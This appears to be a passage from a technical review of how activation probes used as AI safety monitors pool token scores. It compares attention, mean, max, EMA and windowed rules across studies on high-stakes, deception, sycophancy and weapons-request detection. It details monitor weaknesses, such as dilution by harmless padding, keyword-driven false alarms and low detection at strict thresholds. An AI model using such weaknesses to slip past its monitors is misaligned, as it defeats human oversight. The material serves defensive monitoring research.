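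An attention probe's performance therefore depends on its random starting point. Kramár and colleagues found high variance between probes, particularly nonlinear ones, trained from different initialisations. They trained many and kept those that did best on validation data. Bajwa and Poesio, following McKenzie and colleagues, trained three attention probes and averaged their scores. If the linear baseline is trained only once, selecting or averaging several attention probes can produce part of a reported gain.

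In the experiments of McKenzie and colleagues, the mean-pooled probe was strongest on small training sets, and the attention and softmax probes needed a minimum amount of data to reach their best results. The attention probe has twice as many parameters as the mean-pooled one, so it may overfit, that is, learn accidents of the training examples. The softmax probe has no more parameters than the mean-pooled one, so parameter count can't explain why it also needed more data. It probably needs more because its token weights depend on its own scores, so errors in the scores also distort the pooling.

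Finally, positive examples can be too rare for the probe to learn a useful query. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this on safety labels for the outputs of six models. Its probes took as input the angles between each activation and 600 sampled reference points, rather than raw activations, a format meant to let one probe work across several models. On these features, a single-head attention probe did worse than the fixed mean.

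The paper suggests that when evidence for the rarer class is scarce, the probe gets little training signal to attend to the tokens that carry it. One remedy is to give the two classes equal weight in training, which helped the attention probe but brought the mean-pooled probe no overall benefit. With ordinary activations from the monitored model itself, the attention probe came close to the mean-pooled probe in AUROC and at low false positive rates. The architecture was therefore not the whole problem, but even with these activations the learned attention weights brought no clear gain.

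### How widely the weights spread

The token weights of a trained probe show whether it relies mostly on a few tokens or weights them all almost equally. EleutherAI measured this by dividing the entropy of the weights, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ, by the entropy of equal weights on a text of the same length. The ratio is 1 for mean pooling and 0 if one token has all the weight. For the four-token example with logits 0, 0, 3 and 0, it is 0.38.

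The ratio varied a great deal between datasets and generally rose with the number of heads. It would be expected to fall if each extra head specialised in a narrower cue. It rose possibly because all heads start at equal weights and some never need to move far from them. The advantage of eight heads doesn't seem to come from each head finding one decisive token.

Some probes pick out recognisable words. On the biographies, for example, a single-head probe attended to words related to gender. Such examples help show what a probe relies on, but a high weight alone doesn't show that a token mattered, because the token's score may be close to zero.

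### The precedent in vision

Researchers who evaluate image models face the same pooling problem. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Many of these models also have a class token, an extra token meant to represent the whole image. A linear probe usually takes that token as input, or the average of the patches if the model has no class token.

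Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, compared linear probes with attentive ones on a range of image models. Their own probe learns 32 queries by default. Each query produces a weighted average of the patches, and a linear classifier takes these averages as input. The accuracies below are for ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories.

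| Model | What pre-training rewards | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | A consistent description of the whole image | 77.3% | 77.8% | +0.5 |
| CLIP | Matching whole images to captions | 82.3% | 83.4% | +1.1 |
| MAE (medium size) | Reconstructing hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% | +7.9 |
| SimMIM | Reconstructing hidden patches | 51.5% | 65.1% | +13.6 |
| DiT | Removing noise from images | 32.7% | 57.0% | +24.3 |

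Learned pooling helps most when pre-training shapes the representations of individual patches but does not train the model to summarise the image in one place. It adds little when the model already produces such a summary.

The attentive design also adds a learned projection of the patches before the classifier, so the gains in the table don't come from token weights alone. Psomas and colleagues report simpler variants on MAE that separate the two effects. Averaging the patches gave 66.7%, and a single learned query without the projection gave 71.7%. The classifier was linear in both, so the five-point gain comes from the learned token weights. The full design reached 74.8% with eight queries and 75.6% with 32, with no further gain at 128.

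Adding the projection to plain averaging raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. The projection should not change what the probe can express, because two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one. The extra 1.3 points must therefore come from how training proceeds, much like the effect of the optimiser in EleutherAI's tests.

With too little training, the attentive probe could score below the linear probe. On MAE, it reached only 60.0% after 10 passes through the data, while a fully trained linear probe reached 67.7%. The attentive probe needed the full 90 passes to reach 75.6%. On most of the other models, 10 passes were nearly enough.

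Psomas and colleagues also tested whether focused weights matter. They replaced the weights of one query or head at a time with equal weights and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell more when the original weights had low entropy and when they were concentrated on the object in the picture. With several queries, different queries focused on different parts, such as the tails, beaks and feet of birds.

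Language models that predict the next token have no position trained to summarise a whole text, which suggests that learned pooling could help them too. The analogy is loose, though, as learned pooling gained only 1.1 points over averaging the patches in AIMv2, an image model also trained to predict what comes next. The layer may matter as much as the type of training. In MAE, the attentive probe's advantage was 7.9 points at the last of 12 layers and 23.8 points at layer 6, and probes on language models often read from the middle layers.

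## Pooling rules compared on high-stakes conversations and other safety labels

McKenzie and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of pooling rules for safety labels on text. They built six probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a language model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as when a user asks for medical or investment advice. All six probes score tokens with a weighted sum and differ in how they pool, so nonlinear scoring can't explain any difference between them.

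### Six probes with a linear scorer

The probes use last-token, mean and max pooling, the softmax and attention rules from the previous section, and the max of rolling means. The rolling-means rule averages the token scores within a sliding window, here 40 tokens long, and keeps the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B with three different random seeds, and tuned the training settings separately for each design.

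GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training texts. It generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, then wrote a message that someone in each might send. In one pair, a resident of a coastal town asks how to gather evidence against a chemical plant that dumps waste illegally, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. The team discarded messages that had ambiguous stakes or relied on telltale words.

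For testing, the team also had GPT-4o label six existing text datasets. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

| Collection | Content | Test examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 23 |
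| ToolACE | Conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social-media posts | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

The probes were trained on synthetic texts averaging 99 tokens and tested on texts up to eight times as long.

### A small lead that changed hands

The attention, softmax and mean-pooled probes did best, though McKenzie and colleagues call the attention probe's lead over the other two small. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. The probes that used the maximum or the max of rolling means also trailed, except on MTS Dialog, where they nearly matched the top three. The paper shows these results only as a chart, so the ranking is clearer than the exact size of the gaps.

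The attention probe had the highest mean AUROC, above 0.95, on the development data, which the team used to compare designs. On the test data, its mean was 0.916 and the softmax probe was slightly ahead. The test average also includes Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, which have no development examples. On Mental Health, the softmax probe beat a small language model that the team had fine-tuned as a monitor, and the attention probe did not. At least part of the reversal therefore comes from a dataset that played no role in choosing the design. The attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight from synthetic messages, and this may transfer less well to unfamiliar texts than the softmax probe's simpler rule. On small training sets, plain averaging was better than either.

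Other choices also changed AUROC by a few hundredths. Replacing the monitored Llama-3.3-70B with Llama-3.1-8B lowered the attention probe's mean from 0.916 to 0.887. In a post about the project, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target collection raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97. A developer with a mean-pooled probe would probably gain more from labelling a few dozen real conversations than from switching to attention.

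Learned weights also didn't fix the probes' main weakness, a low detection rate when few false positives are allowed. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, and detection was low on every collection except MT Samples. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20 to 40%, where a false alarm only triggers a check by a more expensive monitor.

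### Does the whole conversation decide the stakes?

McKenzie and colleagues explain the ranking by pointing out that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and only the mean, softmax and attention rules take every token into account. Bajwa and Poesio reproduce a conversation from the Anthropic collection that fits this explanation. A user asks how to strip a car at the roadside for parts, and only the next two turns show that the user means to steal it.

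McKenzie and colleagues suspect that specific words determine the stakes in MTS Dialog, which would favour the maximum. But this dataset is the smallest, with 274 development and 86 test examples, so the exception may not mean much.

The explanation is incomplete, because even a single position can reflect everything before it. How the probes are trained may account for part of the ranking. At any one time, a last-token or max-pooled probe learns from one activation per text, about 8,000 in total, while a mean-pooled probe learns from almost 800,000 activations but still has only 8,000 labels.

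Differences between the training and test texts may also matter. Each training text is a single message, but three of the six collections consist of multi-turn conversations, which may end with a different speaker. When they do, a last-token probe reads a kind of position that was absent from its training data. This affects mean pooling less because the final token is only one of many in the average.

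Testing the probes on new messages of the same kind as the training texts can show how much the label itself contributes. Bajwa and Poesio did this with the same synthetic data and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also tested on the Anthropic conversations. The table shows the share of high-stakes cases that their logistic-regression probes caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Pooling | AUROC, synthetic messages | Caught | AUROC, Anthropic conversations | Caught |
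|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.968 | 68.4% | 0.686 | 5.5% |
| Mean | 0.993 | 86.2% | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| Attention | 0.996 | 94.4% | 0.755 | 7.3% |

The last-token probe did worst even on messages like those it was trained on, where it missed more than twice as many high-stakes cases as the mean-pooled probe. This supports the idea that evidence of high stakes is spread through the text. The last-token probe's AUROC deficit grew from 0.025 on those messages to 0.088 on the real conversations, so the change of texts probably also hurt its performance.

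On synthetic messages, the attention probe caught 8 percentage points more cases than the mean-pooled probe. But on the Anthropic conversations, it had a lower AUROC than the mean-pooled probe, and all three probes missed more than 90% of cases at this threshold.

On the same Anthropic conversations, the probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.95, almost 0.20 higher than those of Bajwa and Poesio. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the difference to the size of the monitored model. But McKenzie and colleagues also trained an attention probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average AUROC over the six collections was only 0.03 lower than with the 70-billion-parameter model. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training examples and a different layer, and either could have made their probes transfer less well.

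The two studies also pooled different tokens. Chat models mark the start and end of each turn with template tokens, which are the same whatever the user writes. These made up 53% of all tokens in the synthetic training examples. McKenzie and colleagues included them, but Bajwa and Poesio excluded them because they diluted the pooled signal. Unlike a mean-pooled probe, an attention probe can learn to ignore template tokens, so they may explain part of its small lead in the original comparison. Bajwa and Poesio's results are consistent with this, since mean pooling overtook attention on the Anthropic conversations once the template tokens were removed. Rerunning the original comparison with and without these tokens would test this directly.

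### Single words and mixed messages

A probe that uses every token can still weigh the context badly. McKenzie and colleagues tested the attention probe on about 100 difficult prompts they had written. It flagged a harmless question from someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

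The "jammer" message from the previous section had the opposite outcome, because the query put most of the weight on harmless words. For the emergency exit question, the weights evidently didn't shift far enough.

The attention probe's learned weights don't prevent dilution either. When a request for instructions on harassing people followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona, the harmless part lowered the score. Jokes about serious matters could lower it too. A max-pooled probe should be less affected by harmless padding but more easily misled by the word "emergency". This comparison is a prediction, because the team used these prompts only to examine the attention probe.

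But the probe detected more than keywords. A classifier trained on the same texts that used only word statistics did far worse on the test collections.

Some errors come from missing context, which no pooling rule can recover. In ToolACE, a routine request for a stock price can count as high-stakes if a financial company relies on the answer for trading, but the text may not mention this. In Mental Health, the probes wrongly flagged very short posts that lack context, such as "What's the schedule?"

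### The best rule changes with the behaviour

Bajwa and Poesio ran the same pipeline on deception and sycophancy. For deception, they trained the probes on true statements by an assistant instructed to be either honest or deceptive. They cut the last five words of each statement, so that it could still have ended truthfully or falsely, and pooled only the remaining words.

They then used two outside tests of deception. AI Liar has 54 examples, in which the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the situation described beforehand makes one a lie. Roleplaying has 742 examples, in which the answers differ.

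The sycophancy probes were trained on replies to a professor who states a belief, such as which country a city is in. A reply is sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief. The outside test used arithmetic. The table gives the AUROCs of the logistic-regression probes.

| Outside test | Last token | Mean | Attention | Attention minus the better fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 | +0.014 |
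| Deception, AI Liar | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 | +0.015 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 | −0.049 |

On the high-stakes conversations, the attention probe scored 0.019 below mean pooling. Across the four outside tests, it beat last-token pooling every time but beat the better of the two fixed rules only twice, by at most 0.015. EleutherAI similarly found that attention roughly matched whichever fixed rule suited the data on its topic and review datasets.

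The sycophancy result follows from how the replies were written. They share a template, and a sycophantic reply differs from a candid one only in its last content word, which either repeats the user's error or corrects it. Mean pooling dilutes this word, giving it about 8% of the weight in a reply of a dozen tokens, whereas the attention probe gave it 38% in one reply. In a longer, freely written reply, flattery could be spread over several sentences, and the last token might lose its advantage.

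The probes may also have relied partly on whether the reply repeats the user's claim. Honest agreement with true beliefs made up 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples, but Bajwa and Poesio didn't measure how well the probes distinguish it from sycophancy.

The last-token deception probe was trained on words in the middle of sentences, because the training statements were cut short, but the outside tests applied it to the end of complete answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.996 on held-out examples like those in training to 0.818 on AI Liar. The mean-pooled probe's AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.974.

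Much of this loss came from how logistic regression fitted the weights. Bajwa and Poesio also fitted linear probes with a simpler method that takes the difference between the class averages.

| Outside test | Gain from mean over last token, logistic regression | Gain from mean over last token, difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, Anthropic conversations | +0.088 | +0.050 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | −0.022 | −0.077 |
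| Deception, AI Liar | +0.156 | +0.033 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | +0.152 | −0.015 |

On Roleplaying, mean pooling looks essential with one fitting method and slightly harmful with the other. Both methods produce a linear scorer, so even an experiment that keeps the scoring linear can give the wrong impression of pooling if it uses only one of them. On sycophancy, the simple difference of averages at the last token reached 0.879, the best of all five probes and ahead of attention.

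The comparison with attention isn't perfectly matched. Bajwa and Poesio trained the attention probe with a different optimiser and penalty than the fixed-rule probes, and averaged three runs of it. They also picked the layer where a mean-pooled probe best separated the training classes, which may have favoured mean pooling. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily come from such details.

### Learned weights when positive examples are scarce

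These experiments had hundreds or thousands of positive examples. A developer who wants to detect rare misbehaviour may have only a few confirmed cases and an almost unlimited supply of harmless text. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this situation using 1 to 150 positive examples. Their two tasks were recognising spam among company emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and recognising dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs.

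For each number of positives, they trained the probes once with an equal number of negatives and once with all available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. They repeated the training on ten random splits of the data and always tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

They compared attention pooling with last-token, mean, max and softmax pooling. Their max pooling takes the maximum of each coordinate separately, and their softmax pooling has no trainable parameters, unlike the softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues. Only the attention probe learns from the labels which tokens to weight.

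With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, it made almost no difference (0.000 and 0.007), so extra negatives are most useful when positives are scarce. The attention probe was an exception on spam. When positives were scarce, its AUROC was lower if training included all the negatives. With balanced training data, it often caught a high share of spam at a 1% false positive rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that attention probes can identify positives well as long as a large number of negatives doesn't overwhelm them.

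This may be a problem with training more than with attention itself. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, giving the classes equal weight in the loss makes each positive count 350 times as much as each negative. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this for their linear probes with fixed pooling, but they don't describe doing it for the attention probe. Equal class weights helped the attention probe in the previous section's study of portable monitors, so a fair test on the spam data would use them for both designs.

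Having few positive examples also makes it harder to choose a design. With three, hardly any are left for validation, so Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the training settings in advance for their main results. The lack of validation data probably hurts an attention probe more than a logistic regression, because the attention probe's result also depends on the learning rate and the stopping rule.

Artificial examples can make up for some of the shortage. GPT-4o-mini wrote additional spam emails modelled on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these emails raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number of positives ten- or twentyfold made the results worse, possibly because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

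The evidence so far gives little reason to expect learned pooling to help when positives are scarce, though better training might change that. With only a handful of confirmed positives, a fixed rule is the safer starting point. An attention probe becomes worth testing once there are enough positives to set some aside for validation.

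## Windows, running averages and the training loss

Harmful content usually takes more than one token to express. Instructions for an attack run over several sentences, whereas a false alarm may come from a single misleading word. Max pooling does not distinguish between the two, and mean pooling can dilute both in a long text. Some pooling rules therefore detect a stretch of neighbouring tokens with high scores anywhere in the text.

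### Rolling means and moving averages

The max of rolling means is one of the six rules that McKenzie and colleagues compared. It averages the token scores in each window of M consecutive tokens and takes the highest average, so a single token contributes only 1/M of its own score.

An exponential moving average (EMA) does something similar without storing a window. It starts at 0 and changes with each token:

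EMA_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·EMA_(t−1)

The probe's output is the highest value the average reaches. Each token enters the average with weight α, which is multiplied by 1 − α at every later token.

The table compares these rules on token scores that a sigmoid has already mapped to values between 0 and 1.

| Pooling rule | One spike: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | A run: 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | The same run plus 92 tokens at 0 |
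|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| Max of rolling means, M = 3 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| EMA with α = 0.5, then maximum | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The maximum ranks the spike above the run. The mean correctly ranks the run higher in the short text but not in the long one. The rolling means and the EMA rank the run higher in both texts.

Studies differ greatly in how much they smooth. In a window of M tokens, the average token is (M − 1)/2 steps old, and in an EMA it is (1 − α)/α steps old. The two ages are equal when α = 2/(M + 1). An α of 0.5 corresponds to a window of only three tokens, while the 40-token window of McKenzie and colleagues corresponds to an α of about 0.05.

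Applying the sigmoid before averaging limits the effect of extreme tokens, because a single token can then add at most α to the EMA. If the raw scores are averaged instead, at α = 0.5 a single score of 5 among zeros raises the EMA to 2.5, while three consecutive scores of 2 after zeros raise it only to 1.75. Kramár and colleagues average the raw linear scores, so their version gives less protection against extreme tokens.

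### Updating an attention probe token by token

An attention probe seems badly suited to monitoring a model while it writes, because each new token changes the softmax weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe doesn't need to recompute them. Let uₙ be the exponential of token n's logit and sₙ its score. The probe keeps a running numerator N and denominator D:

- Nₙ = Nₙ₋₁ + uₙsₙ
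- Dₙ = Dₙ₋₁ + uₙ
- output after n tokens: Sₙ = Nₙ / Dₙ

For the earlier example with scores −1, −1, 4, −1 and logits 0, 0, 3, 0, the successive outputs are −1, −1, 3.55 and 3.35. The last value matches the full calculation. The probe can discard each activation after using it, so memory stays constant and total computation grows linearly with the length of the text. In practice, the program stores the logarithm of D, because the sum of exponentials can become too large for the computer to represent. The method relies on the query being the same at every step, so it doesn't extend to probes with several layers of attention.

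The update can also take the form of a moving average:

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + βₙ(sₙ − Sₙ₋₁), where βₙ = uₙ / Dₙ

Unlike α, βₙ depends on the new token and on all the tokens before it. The denominator only grows, so a later token needs a larger logit to get the same weight. After 1,000 tokens with a logit of 0, a new token needs a logit of about 6.9 to get half the weight. In an EMA with a fixed α, the weights of earlier tokens decay and each new token gets weight α.

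An operator who acts as soon as the score crosses a threshold in effect takes the maximum score over time. With a threshold of 3.5, the example above triggers an alarm at the third token, although the score for the complete text is 3.35. A probe trained on complete texts can therefore raise more false alarms when it runs continuously.

### When one positive part makes the whole positive

Learning from one label for many parts is called multiple-instance learning. Each training example is a "bag" of instances, here a text and its tokens. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, and negative otherwise. A "harmless" label therefore applies to every token in the text, but a "harmful" label means only that at least one token is harmful.

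Max pooling implements this assumption directly, but *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) warns that training on one instance per bag can be unstable. Averaging conflicts with the assumption, yet *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), a study of detecting sounds in recordings, cites earlier work in which it outperformed max pooling.

A compromise is to train on several high-scoring instances. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) uses the k highest-scoring tokens of each text. In texts with hallucinations, these are the tokens most likely to be errors, and in other texts they are the tokens most easily mistaken for errors.

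Some evidence suggests that learning from all tokens helps even with a simple classifier. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked whether statements were true, comparing a multiple-instance support vector machine, which learns from all tokens, with one trained only on last tokens. The multiple-instance version did better except for two chat models on a dataset of word definitions, where both versions performed about equally.

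The standard theory treats a bag as unordered, so *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) requires a pooling rule to give the same result whatever order the instances are in. The mean, the maximum and an attention probe without a position bias meet this requirement. Windows and moving averages depend on order by design, so that three suspicious tokens in a row count as stronger evidence than the same three scattered over a long text.

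### Which tokens the loss moves

A developer can copy the text's label to every token and compute a loss for each, or pool the scores first and compute one loss for the text. For a text with three tokens that score −2, 0 and 3, the table shows how strongly one training step pushes each score, using cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. The last row uses the loss from Anthropic's 2026 study, which computes a loss per token but gives high-scoring tokens more weight. The calculation treats those weights as fixed during the step.

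| Loss | If the text is harmful: upward push | If the text is harmless: downward push |
|---|---|---|
| Label copied to every token | 0.29, 0.17, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.17, 0.32 |
| One loss after mean pooling | 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 |
| One loss after max pooling | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0, 0, 0.95 |
| Loss per token, weighted by softmax | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.90 |

When every token is given its text's label, training on a harmful text tries most strongly to raise the score of the token that looks least harmful, often an ordinary word. Max pooling and the softmax-weighted loss do little to raise the scores of such tokens. In a harmless text, they mainly lower the score of the token most likely to cause a false alarm.

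*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with two conversations that begin identically, only one of which turns harmful. Copied labels mark the shared beginning as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe can do no better there than a probability of 0.5. That is a reasonable forecast of how the conversation will end if both endings are equally common, but blocking on it would be a mistake because nothing harmful has happened yet.

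More precise labels would remove the ambiguity. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) adds labels at randomly sampled positions in each response and uses a teacher model to locate where unsafe content begins. *Kelp* (2025) keeps the response-level labels but uses a loss that assumes a response starts harmless and later turns harmful. Evaluation also needs precise labels. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) warns that a detector can look effective by reacting to an unsafe question, without recognising when the answer becomes harmful.

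The training loss also determines which pooling rules work with the trained scorer. Suppose a harmless text has ten tokens, one scoring 6 and nine scoring −1. The mean is −0.3, so a mean-pooled probe classifies the text correctly, and training does little to lower the 6. If the maximum then replaces the mean, the same weights produce a false positive. In the tests on Gemini, replacing an attention-trained probe's weighted average with maxima raised the error from 3.53% to 21.93%.

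### One set of weights, two pooling rules

Changing the pooling rule after training can also help, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They wanted a low-compute way to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to get past an earlier safety system.

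The team tested three linear probes:

- The mean probe averaged the activations of all tokens.
- The EMA probe used the same training procedure but applied the weights to each token at test time, followed by a sigmoid, an EMA with α = 0.5 and a maximum.
- The suffix probe read the last token after an added question about whether the text contained harmful biological information.

The baselines were separate language models, fine-tuned as classifiers, that used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the monitored model. They were compared on log-space AUROC, the area under the ROC curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, here from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Random scores would get about 2% on this measure, compared with 50% on ordinary AUROC.

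The mean probe did worse than the smallest language model. The EMA probe landed between the 2% and 9% models and added almost no compute. The mean and EMA probes used the same scoring function, trained the same way, so pooling explains the whole difference between them. The suffix probe performed about as well as the EMA probe but required running the monitored model on the added question, which was assumed to take 3% in compute. Tillman and Mossing's experiment with added questions had a similar result: pooling over tokens recovered much of the information that the model gathers in response to a question.

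The EMA probe succeeded even though training never used its pooling rule, whereas last-token directions failed under max pooling. One difference is that mean pooling trains on every position. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also penalized large weights 100 times more strongly than in their last-token probes, because individual token scores vary much more than their average. This penalty may have hurt the mean probe somewhat, since an average needs less protection from extreme tokens. On much longer texts, the Gemini tests found many more false alarms with the EMA recipe than with the plain mean.

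The people who wrote the 2,500 test prompts were attacking a different system and had no access to these probes, so the results don't show how well either pooling rule holds up against someone trying to defeat it.

### Smoothing and weighting in Constitutional Classifiers++

The 2026 study builds the window into training. At each position, the probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averages its raw scores over the latest 16 tokens to get z̄_t. It then computes a loss for each position and adds them up with softmax weights:

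L = Σ w_t · loss(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k/τ)

Here y is the label of the whole exchange, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high-scoring positions. If one token in a window scores 8 and the other 15 score −1, the window average is −0.44, which is still on the harmless side. A global mean would also suppress this spike, but in a text of several thousand tokens it would suppress 16 harmful tokens too. With window averages, those 16 tokens can fill an entire window.

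The formula resembles that of the softmax probe from McKenzie and colleagues, but their probe uses the weights to combine token scores and then computes a single loss. The Anthropic probe uses the weights only in training, to set how much each position's error counts. At inference, it replaces the window with an exponential moving average (EMA), which requires storing only one number.

The softmax weights increase with the signed score, not its absolute size. Weighting by absolute size would heavily penalise a confident "harmless" score early in a conversation that later turns harmful, even though that score was correct at the time.

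For the main tests, the team trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They set its threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then ran it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain information about weapons of mass destruction. They measured the share of successful attacks that the probe missed.

Training a probe without smoothing or softmax weights amounts to copying the label to every token, and this probe had the most misses. Adding either one reduced the misses, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens was better than shorter or longer ones. The scoring stayed linear, so none of the gain came from a more flexible scoring function. The paper gives these comparisons only as charts, so the order of the results is clearer than the size of each effect.

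The team also tried a loss based on the cumulative maximum, the highest probability reached so far. This loss matches a monitor that stops a response at the first alarm, but only the highest-scoring position receives a training signal. A second version started with ordinary token-level losses and gradually moved to the cumulative maximum. Both did worse than the smoothed softmax loss, apparently because training on several positions helped more than matching the deployment rule exactly.

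The best probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier. The system then combines both scores to judge those exchanges, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. During a month of trials on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%.

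### Averaging the highest windows

He et al. attribute such false alarms to softmax weights that let a few technical terms dominate. They keep the 16-token windows but average the eight highest window scores and compute one loss on the result. A second term in the loss penalises variation among the window scores of harmless texts, with more weight on high-scoring windows. They leave harmful texts out of this penalty because real evidence may occur in several separate places.

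They compared pooling rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The table shows log-space AUROC in percent, averaged over seven collections of harmless texts for the chemical-weapons task and over McKenzie and colleagues' six high-stakes collections.

| Probe | Chemical: Llama | Chemical: Qwen | Chemical: Gemma | High-stakes: Llama | High-stakes: Qwen | High-stakes: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
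| Mean | 55.7 | 48.8 | 54.6 | 67.1 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| Softmax | 67.0 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| Attention | 75.1 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| Rolling attention with MLP scoring | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 68.4 |
| Window with softmax-weighted loss | 78.9 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 68.2 |
| Highest windows with variance penalty | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 67.9 |

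The paper appears to mislabel two Gemma rows for the chemical task. The attention value is most likely 73.8, because the other row's average matches the rolling-attention result given elsewhere.

On the chemical task, the new method beat mean pooling by 24 to 27 points, although both use a linear scorer on the same activations. The rolling attention probe scores tokens with an MLP and still did worse than both linear window probes. Its pooling also differs, so this result doesn't show that MLPs are worse scorers, but the more flexible scorer didn't make up for the other differences.

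The order reversed on high-stakes conversations, where the attention probe led on all three models and even the plain mean beat the new method. According to the paper's text, the new method trailed by at most 1.4 points, but the results for the individual collections imply a gap of 2.4 to 4.4. He and colleagues point to the shorter texts and looser definition of the label as reasons. A local window also fits the label less well if the stakes depend on the whole conversation.

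Within the chemical task, averaging the highest windows improved results by 1.2 to 2.1 points over the softmax-weighted loss, and the variance penalty added another 0.5 to 0.7. On Llama, repeated runs of the new method varied by more than that. The gains were much larger on biological-weapons data, where averaging the highest windows added 12 to 17 points and the penalty another 2 to 3. Applying the penalty to harmful texts as well lowered the chemical results on all three models.

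He and colleagues say that the method gives a harmful verdict only when several windows support it. But the windows in their formula overlap, so one token belongs to up to 16 of them, and a single extreme token could raise all eight of the highest window scores. The method also replaces many weighted losses with one loss on a pooled score. Either change could explain the gain, and testing them separately would show which one does. Both probes use an exponential moving average (EMA) at inference, so the improvement comes from the weights learned in training.

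A test on 448 harmless prompts with biological terms, such as crossword clues and translations, supports only part of the keyword explanation. The new method beat the softmax-weighted loss by 1.5 points of ordinary AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. But every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on this test than on the main biological tests, so pooling alone does not explain the sensitivity to keywords.

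### A gain from reading different activations

Most studies probe the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its results. Each layer's attention and MLP parts contribute separately to that total, and a probe can read either contribution directly. He et al. tested all three sources. On the chemical data, reading the attention or MLP output instead of the residual stream raised log-space AUROC by 7 to 12 points, depending on the model and the pooling rule.

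A linear probe applied to MLP outputs is still linear, because the nonlinear computation is one the monitored model already performs. Comparing this probe with an MLP probe on the residual stream would vary both the input and the scoring function, so a difference in performance could not be attributed to either one alone.

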